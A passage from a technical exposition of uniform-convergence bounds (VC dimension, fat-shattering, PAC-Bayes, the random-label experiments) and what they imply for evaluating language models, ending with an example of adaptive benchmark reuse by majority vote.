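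1. Suppose some model's observed rate on the real sample is more than ε from its true rate, and pick one such model. Its rate on the second sample has variance at most 1/(4n). By Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds large deviations using the variance, this second rate is more than ε/2 from the true rate with probability at most 1/(nε²). If n ≥ 2/ε², that is at most one half. So at least half the time, the model's two observed rates differ by more than ε/2. The probability of a misleading sample is therefore at most twice the probability that some model's two rates differ by that much.
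2. Pair each prompt in the real sample with one in the second sample, and flip a coin for each pair to decide whether they swap places. All 2n prompts are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping them changes no probabilities.
3. Now hold the 2n prompts fixed and consider only the coins. For a single pattern of verdicts, a pair with equal verdicts adds nothing to the difference between the two totals, and any other pair adds +1 or −1 with equal probability. Hoeffding's argument applies to these contributions, which have a range of 2 instead of 1. The two rates differ by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2·exp(−nε²/8).
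4. Models with the same pattern on all 2n prompts have the same two rates however the coins fall. There are at most Π(2n) patterns, so a union bound over patterns covers the whole class.

Together, these steps give the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality for n ≥ 2/ε²:

P(|p̂ − p| > ε for some model in the class) ≤ 4·Π(2n)·exp(−nε²/8)

Vapnik and Chervonenkis's original proof averages over every ordering of the 2n prompts instead of flipping coins. They left out the calculation for a single pattern, calling it "simple but long", and reached the same constants.

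Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives a margin of ε = √(8·ln(4Π(2n)/δ)/n). For a class with finite VC dimension d, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits Π(2n) to roughly a dth power of n, so ln Π(2n) grows much more slowly than n and the margin shrinks to zero as the evaluator adds prompts. The last column below uses this formula with d = 10 and the lemma's limit on Π(2n).

| Prompts | One fixed model | A million fixed models | Every model in a class with d = 10 |
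|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±9.4 points | ±72 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±3.0 points | ±27 points |
| 100,000 | ±0.43 points | ±0.94 points | ±9.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.14 points | ±0.30 points | ±3.3 points |

By this formula, covering the whole class to within ±1.4 points takes about 6.6 million prompts, whereas a single fixed model needs 10,000.

### How much of the margin is slack

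Much of that difference comes from the proof. Replacing the exponent 2nε² with nε²/8 multiplies the required number of prompts by 16, even without the factor for the number of patterns. For severity thresholds, which have VC dimension 1, the inequality gives ±10.7 points at 10,000 prompts. But Pascal Massart proved in 1990 that 2·exp(−2nε²) bounds the failure probability for all thresholds at once. This is the same as Hoeffding's bound for one model, so the margin is ±1.4 points for all of the infinitely many thresholds.

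For general classes, Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, trace how later work tightened the bound. The second-sample argument needs a number of prompts of order (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε². The best possible order in the worst case is

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Removing the extra logarithm took two more ideas. David Haussler proved that a small set of representative behaviours can approximate the whole class. If each behaviour may differ from its representative on up to a share r of the prompts, then (C/r)^d representatives are enough for any n, where C is a constant.

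The other idea, Richard Dudley's *chaining*, approximates each behaviour by a coarse representative and then by finer and finer ones. The coarse steps involve few representatives, so the union bound adds little to the error. The fine steps involve many, but each correction changes the verdicts on only a small share of prompts, so it can add only a small error. The errors from all the steps add up to order √(d/n).

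The theorem does not specify the constant, so an evaluator who needs a number must use a bound with explicit constants, and the number of prompts required varies widely between such bounds. Suppose an evaluator wants to choose, from a class with d = 10, a model whose true pass rate is within 5 points of the best in the class, with 95% confidence. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality would have to hold to within ±2.5 points, which takes about 1.8 million prompts. A condition in Sutherland's lecture notes gives the same guarantee with about 117,000. A simplified version of that condition, with n on only one side, requires 1.5 million.

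### Models with no observed failures

A clean run again allows a much stronger conclusion. Suppose a model has a true failure rate above f but passes all n prompts. On the imaginary second sample, it will fail at least fn/2 prompts with probability at least one half, provided n ≥ 8/f. All of its failures among the 2n prompts then lie in the second sample. If the coins decide which prompt of each pair goes where, each failure has at most a one-half chance of landing there, so the probability that they all do is at most 2^(−fn/2). Counting patterns as before gives

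P(some model with failure rate above f passes every prompt) ≤ 2·Π(2n)·2^(−fn/2)

With d = 10 and 10,000 prompts, any model in the class that passes them all has a failure rate below 2.5%, at 95% confidence. This limit is much tighter than the ±27 points for models in general, because it shrinks roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n. It is still about 80 times higher than the 0.03% limit for a model fixed in advance. After a million prompts without a failure, the limits are 0.039% for any model in the class and 0.0003% for a model fixed in advance.

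The 2.5% limit applies even if a developer waits until the evaluation prompts are drawn and then searches the whole class for a model that passes them all, as long as the class was fixed before the draw.

### Why the VC dimension has to be finite

When a class has infinite VC dimension, these guarantees cannot hold for every prompt distribution. For any n, the class shatters some set of 100n prompts, meaning that it can produce every pattern of passes and failures on them. For every sample of n prompts drawn uniformly from this set, the class therefore contains a behaviour that passes exactly the sampled prompts and fails all the others. Its observed pass rate is 100%, but its true pass rate is at most 1%.

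Hoeffding's bound still holds for each of these behaviours separately, so any one chosen before the sample is drawn would almost certainly score close to its true rate. But each sample misrepresents a different behaviour, and someone who searches the class after seeing the sample can find it.

The same construction works for a finite d that is large compared with n. If d is at least ten times n, some distribution makes the largest gap at least 90 points on every sample. A useful guarantee for the whole class therefore needs the number of prompts to grow in proportion to d. Large neural networks have VC dimensions far above the number of prompts in any evaluation.

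Sutherland's notes also give lower bounds for the task of choosing a good model from the class. One construction puts most of the probability on a single prompt and spreads the rest over d − 1 rare ones, so a typical sample misses more than half of the rare prompts and gives no information about the verdicts on them. For any selection method and any n above d/2, there is a distribution on which some model passes every prompt, but the method has a more than 1% chance of picking a model with a failure rate above (d − 1)/(32n). If no model has to be perfect, the chosen model's pass rate can fall short of the best model's by at least √(d/(320n)), with probability at least 1/64. With d = 10 and 10,000 prompts, this is only 0.18 percentage points, but the dependence on d/n matches the upper bounds. Sutherland combines results of this kind to show that a pass-fail class satisfies uniform convergence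 for all distributions exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and exactly when some method can learn to choose a nearly best member.

The results above concern guarantees that hold for every distribution. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also gave the exact condition for uniform convergence on a particular distribution. It holds if and only if the logarithm of the number of patterns that the class produces on n random prompts, averaged over draws, grows more slowly than n. If this average grows in proportion to n, the class shatters some fixed share of a typical sample, however large the sample.

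For convex regions, whether uniform convergence holds depends on how the prompts are distributed. Convex regions can shatter any number of prompts on a circle, so uniform convergence fails when prompts are spread evenly around the circle. It holds when prompts are spread evenly over a square, because most points then lie inside the convex hull of others and the number of patterns grows slowly enough. An evaluator who knows something about the prompt distribution may therefore get a guarantee even when the VC dimension rules out one that holds for every distribution.

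### Classes of tests

The proof uses only the verdicts, so a class can also consist of criteria applied to a single model. Suppose a judge gives each reply a score from 0 to 100, and the evaluator chooses the pass mark after seeing the scores. Each pass mark is a threshold, so Massart's inequality covers them all, and with 1,000 prompts the margin stays at ±4.3 points whichever mark the evaluator picks. If a pass means a score between two marks, doubling the margin is enough, because the share of scores between them is the difference between two threshold rates. The guarantee does not extend to an evaluator who may write any criterion, because the class of all criteria has infinite VC dimension and includes one that passes only the replies in the sample.

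Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, study tests in a broader sense. They treat a model as a probability distribution over texts and ask how closely it matches the distribution of real texts, given only a random sample of those. A test assigns each text a value between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if a piece of code is correct. For any single test, the evaluator can compare its average over real texts with its average over the model's texts. Given a class of tests, the model's *discrepancy* is the largest such difference over all tests in the class. (Statisticians call it an integral probability metric.)

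If the tests are pass-fail and the class has finite VC dimension, the evaluator can estimate the discrepancy to any accuracy from a large enough sample. By uniform convergence, every test's sample average is within ε of its true average, so the estimate of the largest difference is also off by at most ε. The averages under the model's distribution don't limit the accuracy, because the evaluator knows that distribution.

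If the VC dimension is infinite, this guarantee fails, but the evaluator can still roughly rank two models. Aiyer and colleagues prove that some method always chooses a model whose discrepancy is at most three times the other's, plus a small ε, and that no method can guarantee a factor below 3. If the better model is off by 10 points on its worst test, the evaluator may choose one that is off by nearly 30.

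The factor of 3 goes back to work by Yannis Yatracos in 1985. To see where it comes from, suppose we find the test on which the two models, A and B, differ most, estimate its average on real texts, and choose the closer model, say A. If we ignore sampling error for now and write D for B's discrepancy, then B is at most D from the truth on this test. A is at least as close, so A and B are at most 2D apart. They differ by no more than that on any other test, so A is at most 2D + D = 3D from the truth on every test.

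This method only has to estimate the average of one test, which A and B determine before anyone draws the sample. It needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² texts, regardless of the class. The capacity of the class matters only when the evaluator wants a factor below 3. For the class of all possible pass-fail tests, whose discrepancy is the *total variation distance*, achieving this takes on the order of √N texts, where N is the number of possible texts. For texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, √N is about 10^235.

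### When rare events decide the score

Other measures of fit are worse still, for a reason unrelated to capacity. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages, over real texts, the logarithm of how many times more probable the text really is than the model makes it. The Rényi divergences are a related family, one for each α > 1, with the formula

(1/(α − 1))·log Σ q*(x)^α·q(x)^(1−α)

where q* is the true distribution, q is the model's, and the sum runs over all texts. They approach the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Aiyer and colleagues prove that no finite sample size is enough to rank models by any of these divergences, even up to a constant factor.

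The proof uses two models that differ only on two rare texts. One model gives the first text a probability of one in a million and the second a probability near zero, and the other model does the reverse. One of the two models is the true distribution. A sample of 10,000 texts has a 99% chance of containing neither rare text, in which case the evaluator can't tell which model is correct. The correct model has a divergence of zero, while the wrong model's divergence can be made as large as we like by making the near-zero probability small enough.

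Developers often compare language models by their *perplexity* on held-out text, which depends on the average of −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability the model gave to each text. As the sample grows, this average approaches the KL divergence plus a constant that is the same for every model, but on a finite sample perplexity can't reliably rank models by KL divergence. Aiyer and colleagues show that it can't reliably rank them by total variation distance either. Putting much of the probability on texts nobody would write raises a model's perplexity only a little, because those texts never appear in the sample, whereas a model that gives a single real text a tiny probability may score very badly. Perplexity does rank models correctly by total variation if at least one of them is already very close to the true probability of every text.

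These worst-case results rely on models that can assign arbitrarily small probabilities. If a developer mixes in a 1% chance of a uniformly random token from a vocabulary of 50,000, every token has a probability of at least 2 in 10 million. The average −log probability per token then lies between 0 and 15.4, so by Hoeffding's bound, a sample of 10,000 texts estimates its mean to within 0.21.

The same distinction applies to any single test. Aiyer and colleagues show that a test with bounded values can always be estimated, while sufficiently unbounded values may make even a rough ranking impossible. A pass rate is bounded, so it avoids this problem. If an evaluator instead weighted each failure by the damage it would cause, with no upper limit, the problem would return, because one unsampled failure could outweigh everything in the sample.

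### Graded scores

The VC dimension counts patterns of passes and fails. With continuous scores, almost any class can produce infinitely many lists of scores, most of them too similar to matter. For this reason, *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) calls VC theory inadequate for language models with probabilistic predictions and instead uses the *fat-shattering dimension*, which ignores differences smaller than a chosen size γ.

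A class of scoring functions γ-shatters a set of prompts if we can assign each prompt i a reference level rᵢ so that, for every way of labelling the prompts high or low, some function in the class scores at least rᵢ + γ/2 on each high prompt and at most rᵢ − γ/2 on each low one. The levels must stay the same for all labellings. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set the class can γ-shatter. For pass-fail scores of 0 and 1, with γ at most 1, it equals the VC dimension. (Some papers write γ where this definition has γ/2.)

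One example is the class of all scores between 0 and 1 that never rise as a prompt's severity increases. We can label one prompt low and the next more severe prompt high only if the reference level drops by at least γ between them. Only 1/γ such drops fit between 1 and 0, so the dimension is 10 at γ = 0.1 and 100 at γ = 0.01. It would be infinite if we counted differences of any size.

Alon and colleagues prove that if d is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ, then (d + log(1/δ))/ε² prompts, up to a constant factor, are enough to estimate every average score in the class to within γ + ε. Pass-fail verdicts require the same order of prompts. Drawing more prompts reduces ε but not γ, because the dimension at scale γ does not control finer differences. Earlier results either had an error term that was a constant multiple of γ or needed extra logarithmic factors in the number of prompts.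 *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension* (2023) had already removed a squared logarithmic factor.

*Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the factor of 3 is also the best possible for graded tests, a question Aiyer and colleagues had left open. If a class of bounded tests has a finite fat-shattering dimension at all scales, the evaluator can estimate the discrepancy to any accuracy. Otherwise, the class allows ranking up to a factor of 3 and no better. The proof replaces the count of patterns with a *covering number*, the smallest number of score lists needed to approximate every list the class can produce. Earlier bounds on this number lost a factor of two in the scale, which would have made the proof fail.

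*Scale-Sensitive Shattering* also shows that uniform convergence still holds when prompts and models swap roles. If a sample of prompts can estimate the average score of every model in a class, then a random sample of models can estimate the average score on every prompt. This may require many more models than prompts. For pass-fail verdicts, a class with VC dimension d can have a VC dimension as high as 2^(d+1) − 1 after the swap, which is 2,047 for d = 10.

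For graded tests, a finite dimension at every scale doesn't limit how quickly the number of samples needed grows as the evaluator asks for finer accuracy. Aiyer and colleagues build classes that divide the prompts into blocks and allow every pattern of 0 and 1/k scores on the kth block. At scale γ, only the first 1/γ blocks count, so the dimension is finite. But the later blocks can be as large as we like, so the number of samples needed can grow faster than any formula chosen in advance.

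Knowing other properties of the class can give much better guarantees than knowing only its dimension. For example, a score that never rises as prompts become more severe is an average of threshold functions of severity, so Massart's inequality bounds the error for all such scores at once. With 1,000 prompts, the margin is ±4.3 points, and there is no γ to add.

Guarantees are also easier to obtain when scores change gradually with a small number of parameters. *How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025) considers this case for models of images and text. An evaluator can lay a finite grid over the parameter values, apply the union bound to the grid points, and add a small allowance for the values in between. Suppose there are ten parameters between 0 and 1, and no score changes by more than the largest change in any parameter. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 has about 10^20 points. With 10,000 prompts,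 the union bound over the grid gives ±5.0 points, and moving from any parameter setting to the nearest grid point adds at most 1 point, for a total of ±6.0. This works for graded scores because they change gradually, but a pass-fail verdict can flip with the slightest change in a parameter, so the grid gives no guarantee for settings between its points.

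## Why the bounds are uninformative for large networks, and what replaces them

The obvious model class for a neural network contains every behaviour that some setting of its weights can produce. The VC dimension of this class is so much larger than any evaluation set that the bounds give margins wider than 100 percentage points.

### The VC dimension of a neural network

The number of parameters alone doesn't determine the VC dimension. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, cite the sine curves sin(αx), which have one parameter, α, and infinite VC dimension. A large enough α makes the curve oscillate fast enough to match any pattern on suitably spaced points.

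Ordinary networks are better behaved. Many of them alternate weighted sums with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so their output is piecewise linear. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of such a network, with W parameters in L layers, lies between

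c·WL·log(W/L) and C·WL·log W

for some constants c and C. Their lower bound comes from a network that uses its weights as storage. Each prompt names one of N weights and one of that weight's first m binary digits, and the network returns that digit as its verdict. Since the digits can take any values, the network can produce every pattern on all Nm prompts. With a million weights of ten digits each, the simplest version of the construction has 1,000,322 parameters and 53 layers, and it shatters ten million prompts.

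Language models are transformers, which add attention layers that let each position in a text use information from other positions. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves an upper bound of order LW·log(TW) for a transformer that reads T tokens, and constructs architectures that nearly reach it. The result applies to transformers without layer normalisation that use "hard" attention, which draws only on the best-matching positions.

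Real language models use softmax attention, which weights all positions by exponentials and is harder to analyse. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed architecture with softmax attention, the VC dimension grows no faster than the fourth power of the input length, and constructs a case in which it grows at least linearly. *Parrot Mind* (2023) applies a cruder upper bound to transformers, of order t²W², where t is the number of elementary operations in one run and W is the number of parameters. For a billion parameters and two trillion operations, t²W² is about 4 × 10⁴². The VC dimension is therefore finite, but nobody has a usefully small upper bound for it.

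These results are for yes-or-no answers. Marking the answers against a fixed key swaps the two labels on some prompts but leaves the number of possible patterns unchanged, so the pass-fail behaviours have the same VC dimension. Reasoning before the answer makes little difference. Yang and colleagues show that the number of complete reasoning traces needed to learn a model that reasons first grows only with the logarithm of their length.

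For a transformer with a billion parameters and 24 layers that reads 1,000 tokens, LW·log₂(TW) is about 10¹². The theorems leave the constant factor unspecified, but even if it were one in a million, the VC dimension would be about a million, or 100 times the size of a 10,000-prompt evaluation.

When a class shatters 2n prompts, Π(2n) is 2^(2n), and the margin in the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality is more than √(16·ln 2), or ±333 percentage points. The margin stays this wide until the number of prompts passes half the VC dimension. It excludes nothing until it falls below ±100 points, which takes about 44 prompts per unit of VC dimension, or 440 million for the million-weight example above. A better proof couldn't make the bound informative either, because the largest gap can be 90 points or more when the VC dimension is at least ten times n.

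### Networks that fit random labels

These figures count everything a network could express, and training might reach only a small part of that. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard image networks without changing any settings.

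One network, with 1.65 million parameters, fitted all 50,000 random labels but scored 9.8% on test images, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted its training set perfectly but scored 85.8% on test images. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, another network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Networks also fitted labels for images made of random pixels.

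If a class can match more than half of all pass-fail patterns on n prompts, the Sauer–Shelah lemma implies that its VC dimension is at least n/2. The experiments used ten categories and only a few random labellings, so they don't prove such a figure, but they suggest that training can reach a capacity in the tens of thousands or more. Another measure of capacity, *Rademacher complexity*, is how closely the best member of a class matches random labels on a given sample, averaged over the labels. Zhang and colleagues expect it to be close to its maximum of 1 for these networks, which would make the resulting bound trivial.

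They also switched off the usual safeguards against overfitting. Test accuracy was 85.8% without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the training images, and 89.1% with both, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on them. Several networks still fitted random labels with weight decay on, although AlexNet did not.

The test scores are still reliable. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so Hoeffding's margin for a network fixed in advance is ±1.4 points, far smaller than the gap between 85.8% and 9.8%. The puzzle was why a perfect training score went with good test accuracy in one case and chance-level accuracy in the other.

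Sterkenburg and colleagues review the research that followed. In *benign interpolation*, a model fits its training data perfectly and still does well on new data. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that, as models grow, test error can fall, rise until the model is just large enough to fit the training data, and then fall again, a pattern now known as *double descent*.

The review also explains why a tighter uniform bound can't account for benign interpolation when labels are noisy. Suppose the noise keeps every classifier's true error at 5% or above. A classifier that fits its training data perfectly has zero training error, so the gap between its training and true error is at least 5 points, however much data it was trained on.

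According to most proposed explanations, the training method favours simple models among those that fit. For linear models, for example, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems connect generalisation to the capacity of a *class*, and they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single model. The classical guarantee applies equally well to a small class of very complicated models, because such a class has low capacity. In their view, calling small weights "simple" implies support from the classical theorems that has not been proved. They seem right about the guarantees, but the preference for small weights may still be the correct explanation.

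### A case where uniform convergence must fail

After these experiments, many researchers tried to prove bounds for smaller classes of networks, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) checked some of these bounds on networks that classify handwritten digits. As the number of training examples m grew, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68, because the weights moved further during training.

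They then constructed a case in which no choice of class would help. Each input has a few coordinates that carry its label, +1 or −1, and many more that contain only random noise. One step of training sets the classifier's weights to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

- On a training example with label +1, the informative coordinates contribute 4 to the score, and the example's own noise contributes about 32. The total is positive, so the answer is correct.
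- On a new example with label +1, the noise is almost perpendicular to anything in the weights and contributes almost nothing. The score is about 4, which is still correct.
- If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the score becomes 4 − 32 = −28. The classifier gets the whole altered set wrong.

Because the noise is symmetric, the altered set is as probable as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a small share δ of sets, but the excluded sets must be the same for every classifier. Such a small share can't include one set from every pair of original and altered sets. Some classifier is therefore almost always right on new inputs but wrong on every example in a set that the bound must cover, so the bound must be close to 100 percentage points. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all with tiny true error.

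The same thing happened with a network of 100,000 hidden units trained to tell apart points on two spheres of nearly equal size in 1,000 dimensions. The network misclassified every point in a set made by moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label, even though its error on fresh points fell steadily with more training data.

Nagarajan and Kolter say that their results apply only to bounds that limit the gap between training and test error in both directions, and that they don't rule out uniform convergence for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. They conjecture that the results extend to deep networks in general. Hoeffding's bound still holds for any single trained classifier tested on fresh data.

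Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that uniform convergence can still bound part of the generalisation gap. They studied linear regression with more coefficients than observations, in which the fitted model reproduces every label, noise included. They proved that no class containing the fitted models with high probability has a uniform bound that shrinks to zero. They then compared each fitted model with a surrogate, fitted to the same inputs after removing the noise from the labels. Under suitable conditions on the inputs, uniform convergence holds for the surrogates. The original model's gap is the surrogate's gap plus the differences between the two models in true error and in training error, which other methods can bound. A later correction to the paper strengthened the required conditions.

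### The objection that VC theory is irrelevant

Skalse argues that VC theory still applies to neural networks, because its theorems hold for any class and ordinary networks have finite VC dimension. The theorems give worst-case bounds, which are nearly tight in the worst case. For a large network, someone can construct a labelling rule and a distribution of inputs that take an enormous amount of data to learn, but everyday data are nothing like these.

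*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that uniform convergence is necessary for learning on *every* distribution, but may not explain why a particular training method works on a particular distribution, which is the puzzle about deep learning.

An evaluator has an even narrower question, which is how one model, or a shortlist, performs on one distribution of prompts. The VC bound for the whole architecture is as wide as ±333 points because it also covers every setting of the weights that training would never reach and nobody would deploy. An evaluator with fresh prompts doesn't need that coverage.

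The architecture's capacity does matter if the evaluation prompts leak into the training data. The random-label experiments show that even a perfect score may then be little evidence of how the model performs on unseen prompts.

### Paying only for the candidates

If a developer saves 1,000 checkpoints (successive versions of a model during training) before the evaluator draws 10,000 prompts, the union bound gives a margin of error of ±2.3 points for estimating all their true pass rates at once. The bound uses only the evaluation set, and it still holds if the developer releases the checkpoint that scores best.

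The candidates don't all need the same margin. Give each candidate h a probability P(h), with the probabilities adding up to at most 1, and allow its interval a chance P(h)·δ of being wrong. The total chance of any error is then at most δ, and Hoeffding's bound gives candidate h a margin of

√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

Statisticians call P a *prior*, but it doesn't have to reflect anyone's beliefs. The guarantee holds for any P chosen without looking at the sample, and a bad choice only makes the margins wider. *PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the guarantee to models drawn at random from a final distribution Q. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the KL divergence from P to Q and add small extra terms.

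If all candidates are equally probable, ln(1/P) is the logarithm of the number of candidates. The table uses 10,000 prompts, 95% confidence and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| What the developer may choose after seeing the results | ln(1/P) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one fixed model) | 0 | ±1.4 points |
| One of 1,000 checkpoints | 6.9 | ±2.3 points |
| Any instruction of 20 tokens | 216 | ±10.5 points |
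| Any instruction of 200 tokens | 2,164 | ±33 points |
| Any instruction of 2,000 tokens | 21,640 | ±104 points |
| Any network described by a one-megabyte file | 5.5 million | ±1,700 points |
| Any setting of a billion 16-bit weights | 11 billion | ±74,000 points |

The bound in the last row counts only the weight settings that a computer can store, but it is still useless for large networks, since a margin of ±5 points would require about 2.2 trillion prompts. The problem therefore isn't caused by treating weights as real numbers with unlimited digits.

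### System prompts as the candidates

Developers often change only a model's *system prompt*, the standing instructions placed before each user's message, and not its weights. The candidates are then pieces of text. Most 20-token strings are gibberish that no developer would write. A language model is a good prior over the candidates because it gives sensible instructions far more probability than random strings.

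Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, applied this to CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. Writing one caption per category turns CLIP into a classifier. They built captions token by token to maximise accuracy on the training images, and used a separate language model for P.

For ImageNet, this bounded the error on new images at 31.9%, within 6 points of the error measured on test images. The best comparable bound listed for ordinary image networks was 93.0%. For CIFAR-10, the bound was 6.3%, compared with 58.2% for ordinary networks. These bounds use the same images that guided the search, so they need no separate evaluation set. But they require that the images are independent draws and that nobody used them to build CLIP or the prior.

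ImageNet has over a million images, but someone writing a system prompt may have only a hundred or so examples. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech with at most 160 examples per prompt. Their prior was a language model given a short description of the task. An automatic search for the prompt with the best bound selected "Is this hate speech?", which had ln(1/P) = 17.4.

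That prompt had an error of 13.1% on the examples used in the search and 11.2% on test data. The reported upper bound, at 90% confidence, was 46.8%. A longer prompt, optimised for accuracy alone, had a lower error on the search examples, 8.7%, but its ln(1/P) was 83 and its bound was above 100%.

The formula printed in the paper gives 61% for these inputs. The reported 46.8% follows only if we halve the formula's last term. It is still a valid upper limit, because the printed formula simplifies a sharper inequality that gives 37%. Madras and colleagues don't consider 46.8% low enough to be useful.

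Fresh data would give a much tighter bound. If the developer had fixed the prompt first and then found the same 13.1% error on 160 new examples, Hoeffding's bound would limit the true error to 21.6% at the same confidence. However, the developer would have had to collect those extra examples, which a bound on the search data doesn't require.

The number of possible prompts also limits the VC dimension. Dooley and colleagues define a *split VC dimension*, which measures the capacity of a single trained transformer when part of its input is treated as its parameters. Their general upper limit grows as the sixth power of the input length, but counting prompts gives a better limit for text. There are 50,000²⁰ possible instructions of 20 tokens, so the class they generate has a VC dimension of at most 312. Dooley and colleagues also show that the split VC dimension can grow in proportion to the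 input length, using a one-layer transformer that looks up the digit at a requested position in its input. A long system prompt can similarly hold a table of answers to the evaluation.

Measuring VC dimension directly is infeasible for all but tiny sets of questions, since a test of whether prompts shatter 20 questions would have to find over a million different patterns. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* therefore counts the subject categories in which a model is accurate and well calibrated, treating the model with varying prompts and random decoding as the hypothesis class. The paper states that these counts are not estimates of VC dimension.

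### Priors over networks and compressed models

In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) derived a PAC-Bayes bound for the networks themselves. It is based on the probability that a network drawn at random from the prior would label every training example correctly. This probability depends on the labels, so the bound, unlike the VC dimension, can differ between real and random labels.

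In tests on 19 architectures and five image datasets, the bound gave error limits below 100% and followed the changes in true error as the data, the architecture and the number of training examples varied. It did not capture differences between training methods, and the paper describes the evidence on its rigour as promising but not conclusive. The bound concerns what a network learned from its training data and needs no evaluation set.

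Another prior comes from compression. If a network can be described in b bits, a prior based on that code gives it a probability of at least 2^(−b), so ln(1/P) is at most 0.69·b. For a one-megabyte description, a margin of ±5 points requires about 1.1 billion independent examples, which is possible for a training set but not for an evaluation set.

Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used this approach in 2024 to get informative bounds for language models. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, describe the method and its main drawback. The bound covers the average loss on new text and assumes that the text sequences are independent draws. Lotfi and colleagues kept the loss finite by mixing a little uniform randomness into each prediction. The bound applies to the compressed model, which performs substantially worse than the original,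 so it doesn't guarantee the performance of the model people use.

Some of the lowest published bounds for image networks use part of the training data to choose the prior. For ImageNet, this reduced the compression bound of an earlier paper by Lotfi's group from 93.0% to 40.9%. But Akinwande and colleagues report that Lotfi's group considers many such bounds to be effectively validation bounds, because they use part of the data much as an evaluator uses a held-out set. An evaluator who only wants to know the error rate can take this as a reason to use a held-out set instead.

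### Sparse features and embeddings

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal try to avoid compressing the weights. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that approximates the model's internal activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Their measure of capacity is

A·ln(eM/A)

where M is the number of features in the dictionary and A is the number that appear anywhere in the data. This is an upper limit on the logarithm of the number of ways to choose A features out of M. The model and the autoencoder stay fixed, and the bound uses held-out text. Besides independent sequences, it needs a pool of A features that covers nearly all inputs, and it adds the loss caused by the autoencoder's approximation.

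The reported bounds for two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, are better than random guessing with about 50,000 held-out samples. The larger Gemma-2B needed fewer samples than GPT-2 Small.

If 10,000 of 25,000 features are active and there are 50,000 samples, the capacity term alone adds about 44% of the loss's range, whereas Hoeffding's margin for the fixed model would be 0.6%. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that Hoeffding's bound is tighter, but justify theirs as a link between generalisation and internal structure. Their bound seems to have little use as a guarantee, because nobody chose the model from the class of feature pools that the bound counts.

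*How Much Data Is Enough?* bases its capacity measure on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent prompts inside a model. An embedding may have hundreds of coordinates, but most of the variation between prompts often lies in a few directions. The paper considers the classifiers produced by varying the prompt of an image-and-text model, with medical uses in mind. It assumes that the model's outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the embedding. Under this assumption, the number of samples needed to estimate accuracy and calibration for all these classifiers at once depends on how many directions account for most of the variation.

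In the grid argument from the previous section, with 10,000 samples and a grid spacing of 0.01, covering 20 directions instead of 768 would narrow the margin from about ±42 points to ±6.9. Both figures exclude the small allowance for prompts between grid points. The smaller margin is valid only if the other 748 directions barely affect the output. An evaluator would have to check this for the model being tested, because a direction in which prompts rarely vary can still have a large effect on the output.

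## What happens when the same prompts are used repeatedly

The union bound still holds when a developer releases the best of many models, provided the developer fixed them all before the evaluator drew the prompts. In practice, developers usually build each new model in response to earlier scores on the same prompts, which is called adaptive reuse. The second model then depends on the first one's score, and therefore on which prompts the evaluator happened to draw.

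Once the developer uses scores to decide which model to test next, the union bound has to cover every model that any sequence of scores could have led to. That number can be enormous even if the developer tests only a few hundred models.

### A majority vote that beats the benchmark

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 yes-no questions with a secret answer key, and a developer submits 400 lists of random answers. Each list gets about half the questions right, and its score has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If a list scores below 50%, the developer reverses all its answers, so a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%. The lists then score 50.4% on average.

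The developer then combines the lists by taking the most common answer to each question. On a typical question, about 201.6 of the 400 lists are right, compared with the 200 expected from guessing. This excess is small relative to the count's standard deviation of 10, but it makes the majority answer right on 56.3% of the questions. If the lists also contain random answers to questions outside the benchmark, the majority answer is right on only half of those.

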